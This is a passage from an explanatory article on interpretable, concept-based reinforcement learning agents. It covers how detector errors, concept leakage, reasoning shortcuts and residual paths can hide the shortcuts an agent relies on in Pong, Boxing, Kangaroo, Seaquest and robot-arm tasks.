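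The table gives scores with true objects read from memory and with detected objects. "All" and "pruned" describe the concepts the agent received, and the layer counts describe the network PPO trained.

| Setting | Network, true objects | Rules, true objects | Network, detected objects | Rules, detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all, 2 layers | 17.4 | 4.8 | 16.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong, all, 1 layer | 17.0 | −15.8 | 5.4 | −3.2 |
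| Pong, pruned, 2 layers | 19.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Pong, pruned, 1 layer | 14.6 | 10.6 | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Boxing, all, 2 layers | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |
| Boxing, all, 1 layer | 97.0 | 77.4 | 56.8 | 9.2 |
| Boxing, pruned, 2 layers | 78.8 | 67.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Boxing, pruned, 1 layer | 47.4 | 46.0 | 38.4 | 38.2 |

The best rule-based agent in Pong scored 14.4 with detected objects, close to the 16.4 of an ordinary pixel agent. The corresponding agent with all concepts scored −7.6. The network behind its rules still scored 16.8, so most of the loss came from converting the network into rules rather than from the detector. ECLAIRE, which does the conversion, learns from recordings of the network's play in which a quarter of the actions are random. Unlike VIPER, it does not run the rules in the game and add the situations they reach to its training data, which may be why some rule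 sets did so badly.

In Boxing, using detected objects lowered the score more than extracting rules did. With all concepts and two layers, switching from true to detected objects lowered the network's score by 28 points, and extracting rules lowered it by another 13. Yet the detector's F-score was higher in Boxing than in Pong, so a good detection score does not guarantee good play. The boxers change shape when they punch, which might shift their estimated positions enough to affect play.

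The Boxing results also help to explain why the guided SCoBots in the original study scored 28 points less than the unguided ones. Pruning, distillation or both may have caused that gap. Here, with true objects and two layers, pruning lowered the network's score from 93.0 to 78.8, and rule extraction then lowered it to 67.2. Both steps therefore probably contributed, although each setting had only one training run and the rules came from a different algorithm.

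The extracted rules are hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there are many of them, that their conditions are long, and that several rules with different actions can apply at once. When that happens, the agent follows the rule with the highest confidence. Finding a shortcut by reading such a policy would be difficult.

### When the detector misses the ball

The detector often failed to find the ball in Pong. An overall F-score can hide this because the two paddles are much easier to find. A detector that always found both paddles and never found the ball would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%, for an F1 score of 80%.

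A missing object also gives the policy misleading values. According to Grandien and colleagues, the SCoBot code sets every relation involving a missing object to zero. If the ball goes missing, its vertical distance from the agent's paddle becomes zero, the same value as when the ball is level with the paddle. An agent that follows the ball would then leave its paddle where it is.

This detail may also explain the collapse on NoEnemy. If the original SCoBots used the same rule there, the distance to the hidden enemy was always zero, and an agent that follows the enemy would have received no signal to move.

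A detector that often misses the ball could lead an agent to rely on the enemy's paddle, because the paddle is larger, easier to detect and stays nearly level with the ball. This is an inference, since Grandien and colleagues did not test their agents on NoEnemy or LazyEnemy, or check whether the rules used the enemy.

Their best rule-based Pong agent could not have shown the problem because it received the same pruned concepts as the repaired SCoBot, which leave out the enemy. The score of 14.4 shows that a learned detector can support decent play after a person has removed the shortcut, but not that the agent would have avoided the shortcut by itself.

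In Skiing, the detector labeled many trees as the player, so a value called "distance from the player to the flag" could be the distance from a tree to the flag. The researchers did not train agents on Skiing, partly because its delayed reward already makes the game difficult.

### Learning concepts from labels

Instead of detecting objects and computing relations with fixed formulas, a network can learn to predict concept values directly from the image. This usually requires labeled examples. An agent may encounter millions of states in training, far too many for people to label, so Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to choose the most useful ones. In Pong, it uses 5,000 labeled states over five rounds. Each round has four steps:

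1. The current policy plays, and the program keeps each state with a probability of 10% until it has 4,000 candidates. This avoids long runs of nearly identical frames.
2. Five concept networks, trained on the labels collected so far, predict the concepts in every candidate.
3. The program requests labels for the 200 candidates on which the networks disagree most, and retrains the five networks. It repeats this until it has 1,000 new labels.
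4. The agent's own concept network trains on all the labels. The program then freezes it and trains the action part with PPO.

For concepts with a fixed set of possible values, the disagreement is 1 minus the share of networks that give the most common prediction. If three of the five networks predict that the ball is at 40 and the other two predict 41 and 45, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Repeating the rounds matters because a skilled agent reaches states that an unskilled agent never reaches.

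In all five environments, LICORICE reached at least 99% of the reward available with perfect concepts. It used 300 labels in each of two small grid worlds, 500 in a pole-balancing task and 3,000 in Boxing. An earlier method that labels every state used 1 to 15 million labels. Each part of the algorithm helped in at least one environment. With a single round, for example, the agent earned 53% of the reward in the pole-balancing task.

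The Pong results show a problem with judging concepts by the agent's score. All the methods in the table except the last two had a budget of 5,000 labels from a perfect source.

| Method in Pong | Share of maximum reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Label the first states | 98% | 54% |
| Label once, where networks disagree | 94% | 57% |
| Label at random times | 94% | 60% |
| LICORICE | 100% | 24% |
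| LICORICE with labels from GPT-4o | 13% | 71% |
| Label every state | 100% | 0% |

Three agents won almost every point even though more than half of their concept values were wrong. The errors may often have been small, since a ball position off by a single pixel counts as wrong. But the inaccuracy barely showed in the agents' scores, and anyone who took "ball at 40" as exact would usually have been mistaken.

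Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the human labeler with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. GPT-4o worked fairly well in the two grid worlds, where LICORICE earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward. In Pong, the model had to report exact positions on an 84-by-84-pixel screen and compute speeds and accelerations from four frames. It got the ball's position wrong in 98 to 99% of cases. A newer model might produce much better labels, so these figures are a poor guide to what vision-language models can do now.

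### Extra information in a concept's value

An accurate concept value can still mislead a reader if it also carries extra information, a problem known as leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of soft values, such as a probability of 0.85, instead of a hard "yes" or "no".

Suppose a network estimates whether the ball is above the agent's paddle. In two equally common situations, the ball really is above it, but the enemy's paddle is in different places:

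| Enemy's paddle | True concept | Soft value | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the agent's | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| Below the agent's | Yes | 0.85 | Yes |

A policy that moves up when its only input is above 0.9 and down when it is below 0.9 would follow the enemy, even though that input is named "ball above paddle".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

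I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the hard concept, ĉ is the soft value and y is the answer that the model has to predict. H is uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives the reduction in uncertainty about y from learning the soft value when the hard one is already known. In this example, let y be the side the enemy's paddle is on. The hard value leaves two equally likely possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, and the soft value removes it all, so the leakage is 1 bit. If each soft value indicated the correct side only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the leakage 0.53 bits.

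Evidence for leakage comes mainly from image classifiers. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A second network then used the two concept probabilities to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Without leakage, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on what the digit looks like, so it also helps to distinguish a 3 from an 8.

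The concept network in this experiment was trained before the second task existed, so training did not reward it for passing on hidden information. Training both parts of the model together can cause much more leakage. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the bottleneck contained only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the missing concept. A model given only the actual values of the two concepts should therefore rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time, because its two soft values also carried information about the missing concept.

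### Shortcuts inside the concept network

Leakage between concepts is especially relevant to Pong. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes it as a predicted concept containing more information about another concept than the true values would:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here Ĉᵢ is the prediction for one concept, Cᵢ is its true value, and Cⱼ is the true value of another concept. In ordinary Pong, the true heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle already share a lot of information, so this extra amount could be small and hard to measure.

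The more serious danger is that the concept network itself learns the shortcut. A network estimating the ball's height from the image could learn to infer it from the enemy's paddle, which is larger than the ball and almost always at the same height. If a person then pruned the enemy from the concepts and read the policy, the policy would appear to use only the ball, but the agent would still fail on LazyEnemy.

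This possibility applies to LICORICE. None of its seven Pong concepts describes the enemy, but its concept network receives images that show it. The low concept error of 24% suggests that the network usually locates the ball directly, because copying the enemy's height, with a typical error of 4 screen pixels, would give exactly the right value only about a quarter of the time on the smaller image. However, the 24% is an average over all seven concepts, and Ye and colleagues did not test the agents with the enemy frozen or hidden.

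### Reducing leakage

Turning soft values into hard ones leaves much less room for extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that models with hard concepts have no leakage by definition, because the concept network trains separately from the task and passes on only binary values. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image. Errors can also carry information. If a network wrongly answers "ball above" mostly when the enemy is above, the hard answer still gives information about the enemy.

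LICORICE passes only the most likely category of each discrete concept to the part that chooses actions, and it freezes the concept network before training that part. The reward therefore can't train the concept network to encode extra information in the concepts. But some of the Pong concepts have hundreds of categories, so they can carry much more unintended information than a yes-or-no value can.

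Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first added an unnamed value to the bottleneck to hold missing information, but the named values still carried some of it. The second made the concepts uncorrelated, which did not work either, because two values can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. For instance, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² have zero correlation even though x determines x². The researchers recommend penalizing shared information directly when the concepts should be independent. That advice fits Pong poorly, because the true positions of the ball and the enemy are strongly related in training.

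Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists usually leave out something important, and a strict bottleneck then makes the model less accurate. He argues that some leakage is useful as long as people can still improve the model's answers by correcting its concepts, and he recommends training the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values.

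This argument is good if the main purpose is accurate prediction with occasional human help, but less convincing for finding shortcuts, because the leaked information may be exactly what a person needs to know about. Espinosa Zarlenga considers concerns about shortcut learning legitimate, but he treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer them. He also argues that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions when its concept list is incomplete. However, an agent with a strict, incomplete bottleneck may play badly, but a person can still see everything its action selector uses, because it acts only on its listed concepts.

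### Concepts that do not mean what they are called

A network can also satisfy its training signal with wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines this as a model that fits the training labels as well as any model can, while its concept predictions differ from the true ones. In the paper's example, the training data are pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. A network could classify every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. It would then give the correct sum for a 3 and a 7 despite misclassifying both digits.

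More training on the same labels does not correct this, because the training error is already as low as it can be. The proposed remedy is to give the network one labeled image of each digit. Using labeled objects to name the clusters in the end-to-end SCoBot serves a similar purpose, but a name is accurate only if its cluster contains one kind of object, and in Skiing the player's cluster also contained trees.

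The problem gets worse if the model learns its decision rules as well as its concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes joint reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong concepts and wrong rules can combine to give correct answers. For example, suppose a Pong agent's concept "ball above" is true when the ball is below the paddle, and its policy moves down when this concept is true. The agent plays correctly, but anyone who reads the policy would conclude that it moves away from the ball, and correcting the rule to move up would make the agent play badly.

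A Pong agent that learned its concepts only from the reward could also end up with a concept that someone labels "ball height" but that tracks the enemy. The agent would earn nearly the same reward in training either way. Labeling the concepts and training them on several tasks both make such errors less likely, but *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that these measures do not eliminate all joint shortcuts. If all the labeled frames come from ordinary Pong, even correct labels for the ball's height nearly match the enemy's height. Adding labeled frames from LazyEnemy would separate the two.

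### Paths around the bottleneck

Some concept-based models give the decision part additional information straight from the image. Instead of f(c), the decision is

f(c, ψ(x))

where ψ(x) is a set of unnamed values that a network computes from the image x. Designers add such residual paths because an incomplete list of concepts can make a model much less accurate. In an agent, the extra values might describe the walls of a maze that nobody included in the object list.

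Because a residual path can override the concepts, it weakens any conclusion drawn from reading them. Suppose a policy moves up when a total is positive and down when it is negative. The concept "ball above paddle" adds 1, and the residual path subtracts 3 because the enemy's paddle is below. The total is −2, so the agent moves down. Someone who could see only the concepts would find the correct rule about the ball but could not tell why the agent ignored it.

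Pruning the enemy's concept also no longer guarantees that the agent ignores the enemy, because ψ(x) can change with the enemy's position even when every remaining concept stays the same. Changing a concept by hand still shows whether that concept influences the action, but if changing the enemy's concept has no effect, the agent could still be responding to the enemy.

The effect of such a path depends on what information it carries and which component receives it. The optional link in Delfosse and colleagues' design carries only object properties, which have names, so a person can still inspect and prune them. In LICORICE, the critic receives image features that bypass the concepts. These features influence training, because PPO uses the critic's predictions to decide which actions to make more likely, but the trained agent chooses its actions from the concepts alone.

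## Mazes, robots and other tasks beyond simple games

A maze is hard to describe as a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the list gives the positions of the player, ghosts and fruit, but not of the walls. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave mazes and platforms to future work.

Suppose a fruit is 20 pixels to the player's left. In one maze an open corridor leads straight to it, while in another a wall blocks the way and the only route starts by going right. The object lists and relations are identical, so a SCoBot has to choose the same action in both mazes. An agent that always plays in one maze can compensate by memorizing where to turn, since its own coordinates determine which walls are nearby. That could explain why the SCoBots did so badly when Blüml and colleagues changed the maze.

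One remedy is to add a relation for the length of the route to the fruit. Delfosse and colleagues mention A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. But A* needs a map of the walls, which a person or another detector has to supply. If the relation also gave the first step of the route, the decision tree might copy it, and a reader would have to look inside the route finder to learn why the agent turned right.

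### More objects, more relations

The number of relations in a SCoBot grows quickly with the number of objects, because n objects make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four objects make 6 pairs and thirty make 435. For each pair, a SCoBot can compute five numbers: two directed distances, a straight-line distance and the two coordinates of a midpoint. That makes 30 numbers for four objects and 2,175 for thirty. The number of relations among three objects, such as one being between the other two, grows even faster, since four objects make 4 groups of three and thirty make 4,060.

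Training times reflect this growth:

| Game | Unpruned SCoBot | Pruned SCoBot | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 7 h 41 min | 5 h 42 min | 10 h 55 min |
| Kangaroo | 21 h 21 min | 6 h 1 min | 10 h 43 min |
| Seaquest | 25 h 12 min | 8 h 53 min | 10 h 51 min |

The pixel agent takes about the same time in all three games because its image is always the same size. The extra hours are probably the easier problem to solve, because a graphics processor could compute many relations at once.

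Keeping only the nearest objects also limits the growth. Delfosse and colleagues kept the nearest two in Kangaroo and Skiing, and the nearest four in Bowling and Freeway. However, the nearest objects are not always the most important. In Freeway, a fast car farther away can be more dangerous than a slow one nearby.

Large trees are harder to check, and the published trees for Pong already have up to 769 nodes. If a balanced tree grows from 32 leaves to 1,024, each decision takes ten tests instead of five, but there are 32 times as many paths to check.

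In Pong, reading one path was enough to raise the suspicion, probably because the agent relied on the enemy in many states. A shortcut in a larger game might affect only a few situations. If it affects 1% of decisions, a person who reads 100 randomly chosen decisions has a 63% chance of seeing it, but would still have to recognize it as a shortcut. A computer can list every test that involves a given object, but a person has to judge which of those tests are legitimate.

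Pruning a single relation also becomes less effective with more objects, because a network can recover the pruned distance through any third object. With four objects there are two such routes, and with thirty there are 28.

### Masks as concepts for robot arms

A robot with a camera has no console memory from which to read objects. *CDE* describes a method, Concept-Driven Exploration, that gets its concepts from a vision-language model instead:

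1. A language model reads the task, such as opening a microwave door, and names the object to handle, here the door handle.
2. A vision-language model marks the pixels that belong to this object. The result is a segmentation mask.
3. The agent's network turns the camera image into an internal vector and learns to reconstruct the mask from it.
4. The agent gets an extra reward when its reconstruction is poor, which encourages it to explore views of the object that it cannot yet predict.

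The camera sits on the robot's wrist, so the object is often out of view. The network therefore learns two vectors per object, one for when the object is visible and one for when it is not. After training, the agent no longer needs the vision-language model.

The researchers tested CDE on five simulated tasks. They also measured how well the model's masks overlapped the true ones, dividing the area that both masks cover by the area that either covers. A perfect mask scores 1, and a square mask of the right size but shifted sideways by half its width scores a third.

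| Task | Mask overlap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 0.910 | 95% |
| Flip a switch | 0.657 | 90% |
| Open a microwave | 0.228 | 90% |
| Open a cabinet | 0.170 | 90% |
| Turn a knob | 0.007 | 77% |

The average success rate was 88%. A real robot arm lifted the block in 8 of 10 attempts, without further training after the simulation.

The masks for the knob almost never covered it. The paper does not specify whether the agents in the last column trained on these masks. If they did, they succeeded about three quarters of the time with a concept that was nearly always wrong. The robot would then perform well, but people could not rely on the mask to understand its decisions.

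The two effects have the same cause. CDE uses the mask only as a training target, so the internal vector can contain anything else in the image, and the policy acts on that vector. In a test with deliberately damaged masks, CDE succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task, even when the masks were only 25% accurate. The success rate of an agent that received the masks directly, as an additional image channel, fell to 30% on the switch task. The comparison is not entirely fair because the two agents also had different extra rewards. Still, a network that can ignore a bad concept should be more robust, but for the same reason the concept's name is weak evidence of what the network uses.

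The researchers found one fault, in the agent that received the masks directly. This agent earned extra reward in proportion to the number of pixels in the mask. It tended to stay near the object, where the mask looked large, instead of manipulating it, much like the skier who stopped between the flags. The researchers saw this in heatmaps of the arm's position, not by reading a concept. When they gave CDE the same pixel reward in place of its own, its success at lifting the block fell from 95% to 48%. The cause was a badly chosen reward rather than a shortcut like the one in Pong. The paper reports no test that separates the target object from a cue that usually accompanies it.

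### Planning with unnamed objects

Other agents learn to find objects without any names and then plan with them. A network divides the image into a fixed number of slots, each a vector that ideally describes one object. A world model then predicts how the slots will change after an action and what reward will follow. The agent tries out sequences of actions in this model using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on the actions that look promising. If 50 simulations start with "left" 30 times, "right" 15 times and "stop" 5 times, training moves the policy toward probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (The search tree consists of imagined futures. It is not a decision tree that a person can read.)

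In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) tested the object-based agent ObjectZero on two simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot finger has to touch a target before it touches any other object. In the other, an arm has to lift a block. ObjectZero did better than the other object-based agents, but only about as well as EfficientZeroV2, a similar planner that does not divide the scene into objects.

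*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes a later agent from some of the same researchers, tested on eight tasks that include robot manipulation and a first-person shooting game. Early in training, the agent had the highest average score across the tasks, with each score divided by the best that any method achieved on that task. It learned fastest and scored highest on two tasks that require comparing objects, roughly matched its rivals in the shooting game, and did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube.

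These slots are much less readable than a SCoBot's object list. For the block-lifting task, the encoder produces five slots of 64 numbers each. A person can display the pixels that a slot covers and label it "block", but the individual numbers have no known meaning. The agent's relevance scores for the slots would not reveal the Pong shortcut any better than an importance map did.

The encoder sometimes put the cube and the background into the same slot. If a policy then relied on a misleading background, a person could not prune the background without also removing the cube. Neither paper reports using the slots to look for a shortcut. Relations still add computation when the slots are unnamed. Both agents relate every slot to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of slots.

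### Games with several agents

Researchers have also used concept bottlenecks in games with several learning agents. Delfosse and colleagues cite studies by Grupen and colleagues (2022) and Zabounidis and colleagues (2023), and report that the agents in both were easier to interpret and still performed competitively. They give no scores, but add that the 2023 agents trained more stably and needed less experience. Those agents can also bypass the concepts through a residual path. Better interpretability does not show that anyone found a shortcut by reading the concepts.

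Such games seem especially prone to the Pong shortcut. Another agent's position is often useful to know, and it also reflects whatever that agent is reacting to. If the other agent changes its habits, the cue can fail even if the game stays the same. The Foosball matches with ORBiT involved learned opponents but did not test for this.

### Mixing rules with a neural network

Some behavior is hard to express as rules, such as lining up precisely with a monkey before punching it. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combined weighted logical rules with an ordinary neural network:

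π = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z)

Here x is the screen image, z is the object list and β is the network's share of the decision, between 0 and 1. In the version that worked best, β also comes from readable rules. In Kangaroo, these rules give the network more weight when a monkey or coconut is close and the logical policy more weight when nothing is near the player.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. The researchers deliberately did not tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. They wanted to see whether the network would make up for the missing rules. The table gives human-normalized scores:

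| Game | Pixel PPO | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

BlendRL clearly did best, although the human reference seems to differ from the one in the SCoBots paper. On that paper's scale, the guided SCoBots score only about 12 in Seaquest. When the researchers removed the enemies or barrels, BlendRL still averaged between 113 and 263 points, with large variation, while the pixel agents scored 0.

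The agent's reasons are only partly visible because of the network. When a diver is above the submarine in Seaquest, for example, the rules might give "up" a probability of 0.9 and "fire" 0.1, while the network gives the reverse. If β is 0.8, the probability of "up" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the agent fires 74% of the time. A person can see that the network had most of the influence, but not why it preferred to fire. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that the network is less interpretable than the rules. To explain its choices, they offer importance maps, the kind of explanation that failed to reveal the shortcut in Pong.

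Training also makes it less clear which part is responsible for a decision. It includes a bonus for mixing the two:

R = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

The bonus is largest at β = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and falls to 0.33 at β = 0.9. This helps keep the agent from ignoring either part. Rounding β to 0 or 1, an option the researchers mention, would make one part fully responsible for each decision. The network's decisions would remain unexplained, and pruning an object from z would not hide it from the network, because the object would still be in the network's input, x.

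In Seaquest, the agent relied mostly on the rules early in training, then shifted toward the network as it reached stages with more enemies. The later GRAIL study by Shindo and colleagues suggests how this shift can affect the agent's behavior. It reports both points and how often agents reached the joey in Kangaroo or rescued all six divers in Seaquest. The two GRAIL agents started from concept definitions written by different language models.

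| Agent | Kangaroo: points | Joey reached per game | Seaquest: points | Full rescues per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PPO | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| BlendRL | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL, GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL, Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

BlendRL's rules for Seaquest send the submarine toward divers, so someone reading only the rules would expect the agent to rescue them. The agent scored the most points, but when the researchers counted rescues, they found it had never completed one. In Kangaroo, however, BlendRL reached the joey far more often than the other agents did, so adding a network does not always stop an agent from pursuing the goal its rules were written for.

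### Goals that do not fit in a short list

Some goals depend on past events as well as on where objects are now. Suppose a robot has to open a microwave and close it again. The door is closed both before the robot starts and after it finishes, and every object may be in the same place. An agent that knows only current and previous positions cannot tell whether it has completed the task.

A person could fix this by adding a concept such as "the door has been open". Delfosse and colleagues expect people to add relations in this way, and GRAIL makes it easier because nobody has to define each concept exactly. In Kangaroo without enemies, agents that learned the precise meanings of their concepts scored 3,540 and 3,625 points, close to the 3,683 scored by agents with expert definitions. Agents that used the language models' definitions unchanged scored only 1,112 and 910. Shindo and colleagues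 propose extending GRAIL to relations such as "between" and testing it on driving and on robots that work with people. If this succeeds, people could add concepts as tasks require them and still understand each one.

There are also reasons to doubt this. The BlendRL paper describes subtle movements as difficult or even impossible to encode as rules, and the CDE paper makes a similar point about defining concepts such as relative position from camera images. GRAIL still needs people or other programs to supply the objects, the rules and the list of concepts. Its agents reached more goals as their learned concepts moved away from the language model's general definitions, so a useful concept may no longer mean quite what its name suggests.

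In some runs, "left of the ladder" was also true for a ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased toward the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings such a large reward. The researchers found these errors by inspecting the concepts themselves, which they could do because each concept depends on just two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distance to an object, and can be fully shown in a single picture. A concept that depends on thousands of pixels or a long history could not be drawn this way.

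Richer vocabularies will probably have names for most goals, but checking what the names mean will be harder. A self-driving car might need the concept "the passenger is nervous". Its decision tree could test this concept in one readable line, but the value would come from a network that might have learned to detect bumpy roads instead. To find out, someone would have to test the network with calm passengers on bumpy roads and nervous passengers on smooth roads.
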